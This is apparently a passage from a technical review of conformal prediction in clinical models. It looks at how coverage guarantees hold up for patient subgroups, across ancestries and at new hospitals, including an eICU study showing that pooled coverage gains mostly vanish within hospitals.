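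Calibrating by group requires knowing every patient's group and having enough calibration cases in each. Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability*, found on hospital records that several methods that improved coverage for sensitive groups also produced much larger sets. Their own method uses the model's scores to identify patients for whom the model tends to be similarly wrong. It converts each score into an estimated percentile among similar patients, then applies one threshold to the percentiles. On Fitzpatrick17k, *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) also improved coverage across skin types without using the skin-type labels. Both methods have weaker guarantees for groups than Mondrian calibration, whose guarantee holds exactly for each group when the data are exchangeable.

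### Patient groups at new hospitals

Measuring how much a shift adds to a group's coverage gap requires the group's coverage on both held-out source patients and target patients. Medical studies rarely publish both. Lu and colleagues compared set sizes for the mammograms by age, race, breast size and scanner, and found larger sets for some groups, including Hispanic patients and patients imaged with one type of scanner. But they reported coverage at the outside hospital only for all patients together.

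*Improving the reliability of polygenic risk score-based prediction* (2026) varies both the training cohort and the patients' ancestry. Its models predict complications of type 2 diabetes, partly from genetic data, and use Mondrian calibration with a 95% target. With models trained on ADVANCE, a diabetes trial, coverage for heart attacks was 97.3% in White British patients, 97.7% in South Asian patients and 92.4% in patients of African ancestry. With models trained on White British patients, coverage fell to 93.8% in South Asian patients and 90.1% in patients of African ancestry. Patients of African ancestry had the lowest coverage with either training cohort.

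You, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, tested group thresholds on patients from new hospitals. They predicted deaths in hospital from data on the first day of intensive care, using 106,488 patients from 82 eICU hospitals. They grouped patients by whether the hospital had recorded the measurement whose availability varied most between hospitals.

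The table gives the larger of the two groups' deviations from 90% coverage, in percentage points, averaged over ten ways of dividing the hospitals. The last column shows how separate thresholds changed that deviation when You and colleagues computed it for each hospital and averaged the results.

| Model | One threshold | Separate thresholds | Change, patients pooled | Change, within hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
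| Logistic regression | 4.0 | 2.1 | −1.9 | −0.45 |
| Boosted trees | 2.9 | 2.6 | −0.3 | +0.23 |
| Neural network | 2.9 | 1.7 | −1.2 | −0.04 |

Most of the improvement disappears when coverage is measured within each hospital. If a group's coverage is 85% at one hospital and 95% at another of the same size, the pooled figure is 90%, but neither hospital's coverage is 90%. This cancellation explains most of the difference between the pooled and within-hospital results for logistic regression and the neural network. For the boosted trees, pooling gave more weight to hospitals where a group was common, and separate thresholds happened to work better there. The increase for the trees is too small to distinguish from chance.

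Coverage differed much more between outcomes. For the boosted trees with separate thresholds by measurement, overall coverage was 89.5%, but the prediction sets contained "death" for only 16.1% of the patients who died. Fewer than 11% of patients died, so most of the misses that the coverage target allows can fall on them even without a shift.

The 16.1% also depends on how the model scales its probabilities. You et al. multiplied every patient's predicted odds of death by four and recalibrated. The ranking of patients and the overall coverage hardly changed, but the sets now contained "death" for 59.3% of the patients who died. Dividing the odds by four lowered the figure to 2.4%. Higher predicted risks reduce the scores of patients who die and raise those of survivors, so survivors account for more of the misses that the coverage target allows.

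Calibrating separately by predicted risk and outcome raised the coverage of deaths to 90.8% at the new hospitals, but 63.7% of patients then got a prediction set containing both "death" and "survival".
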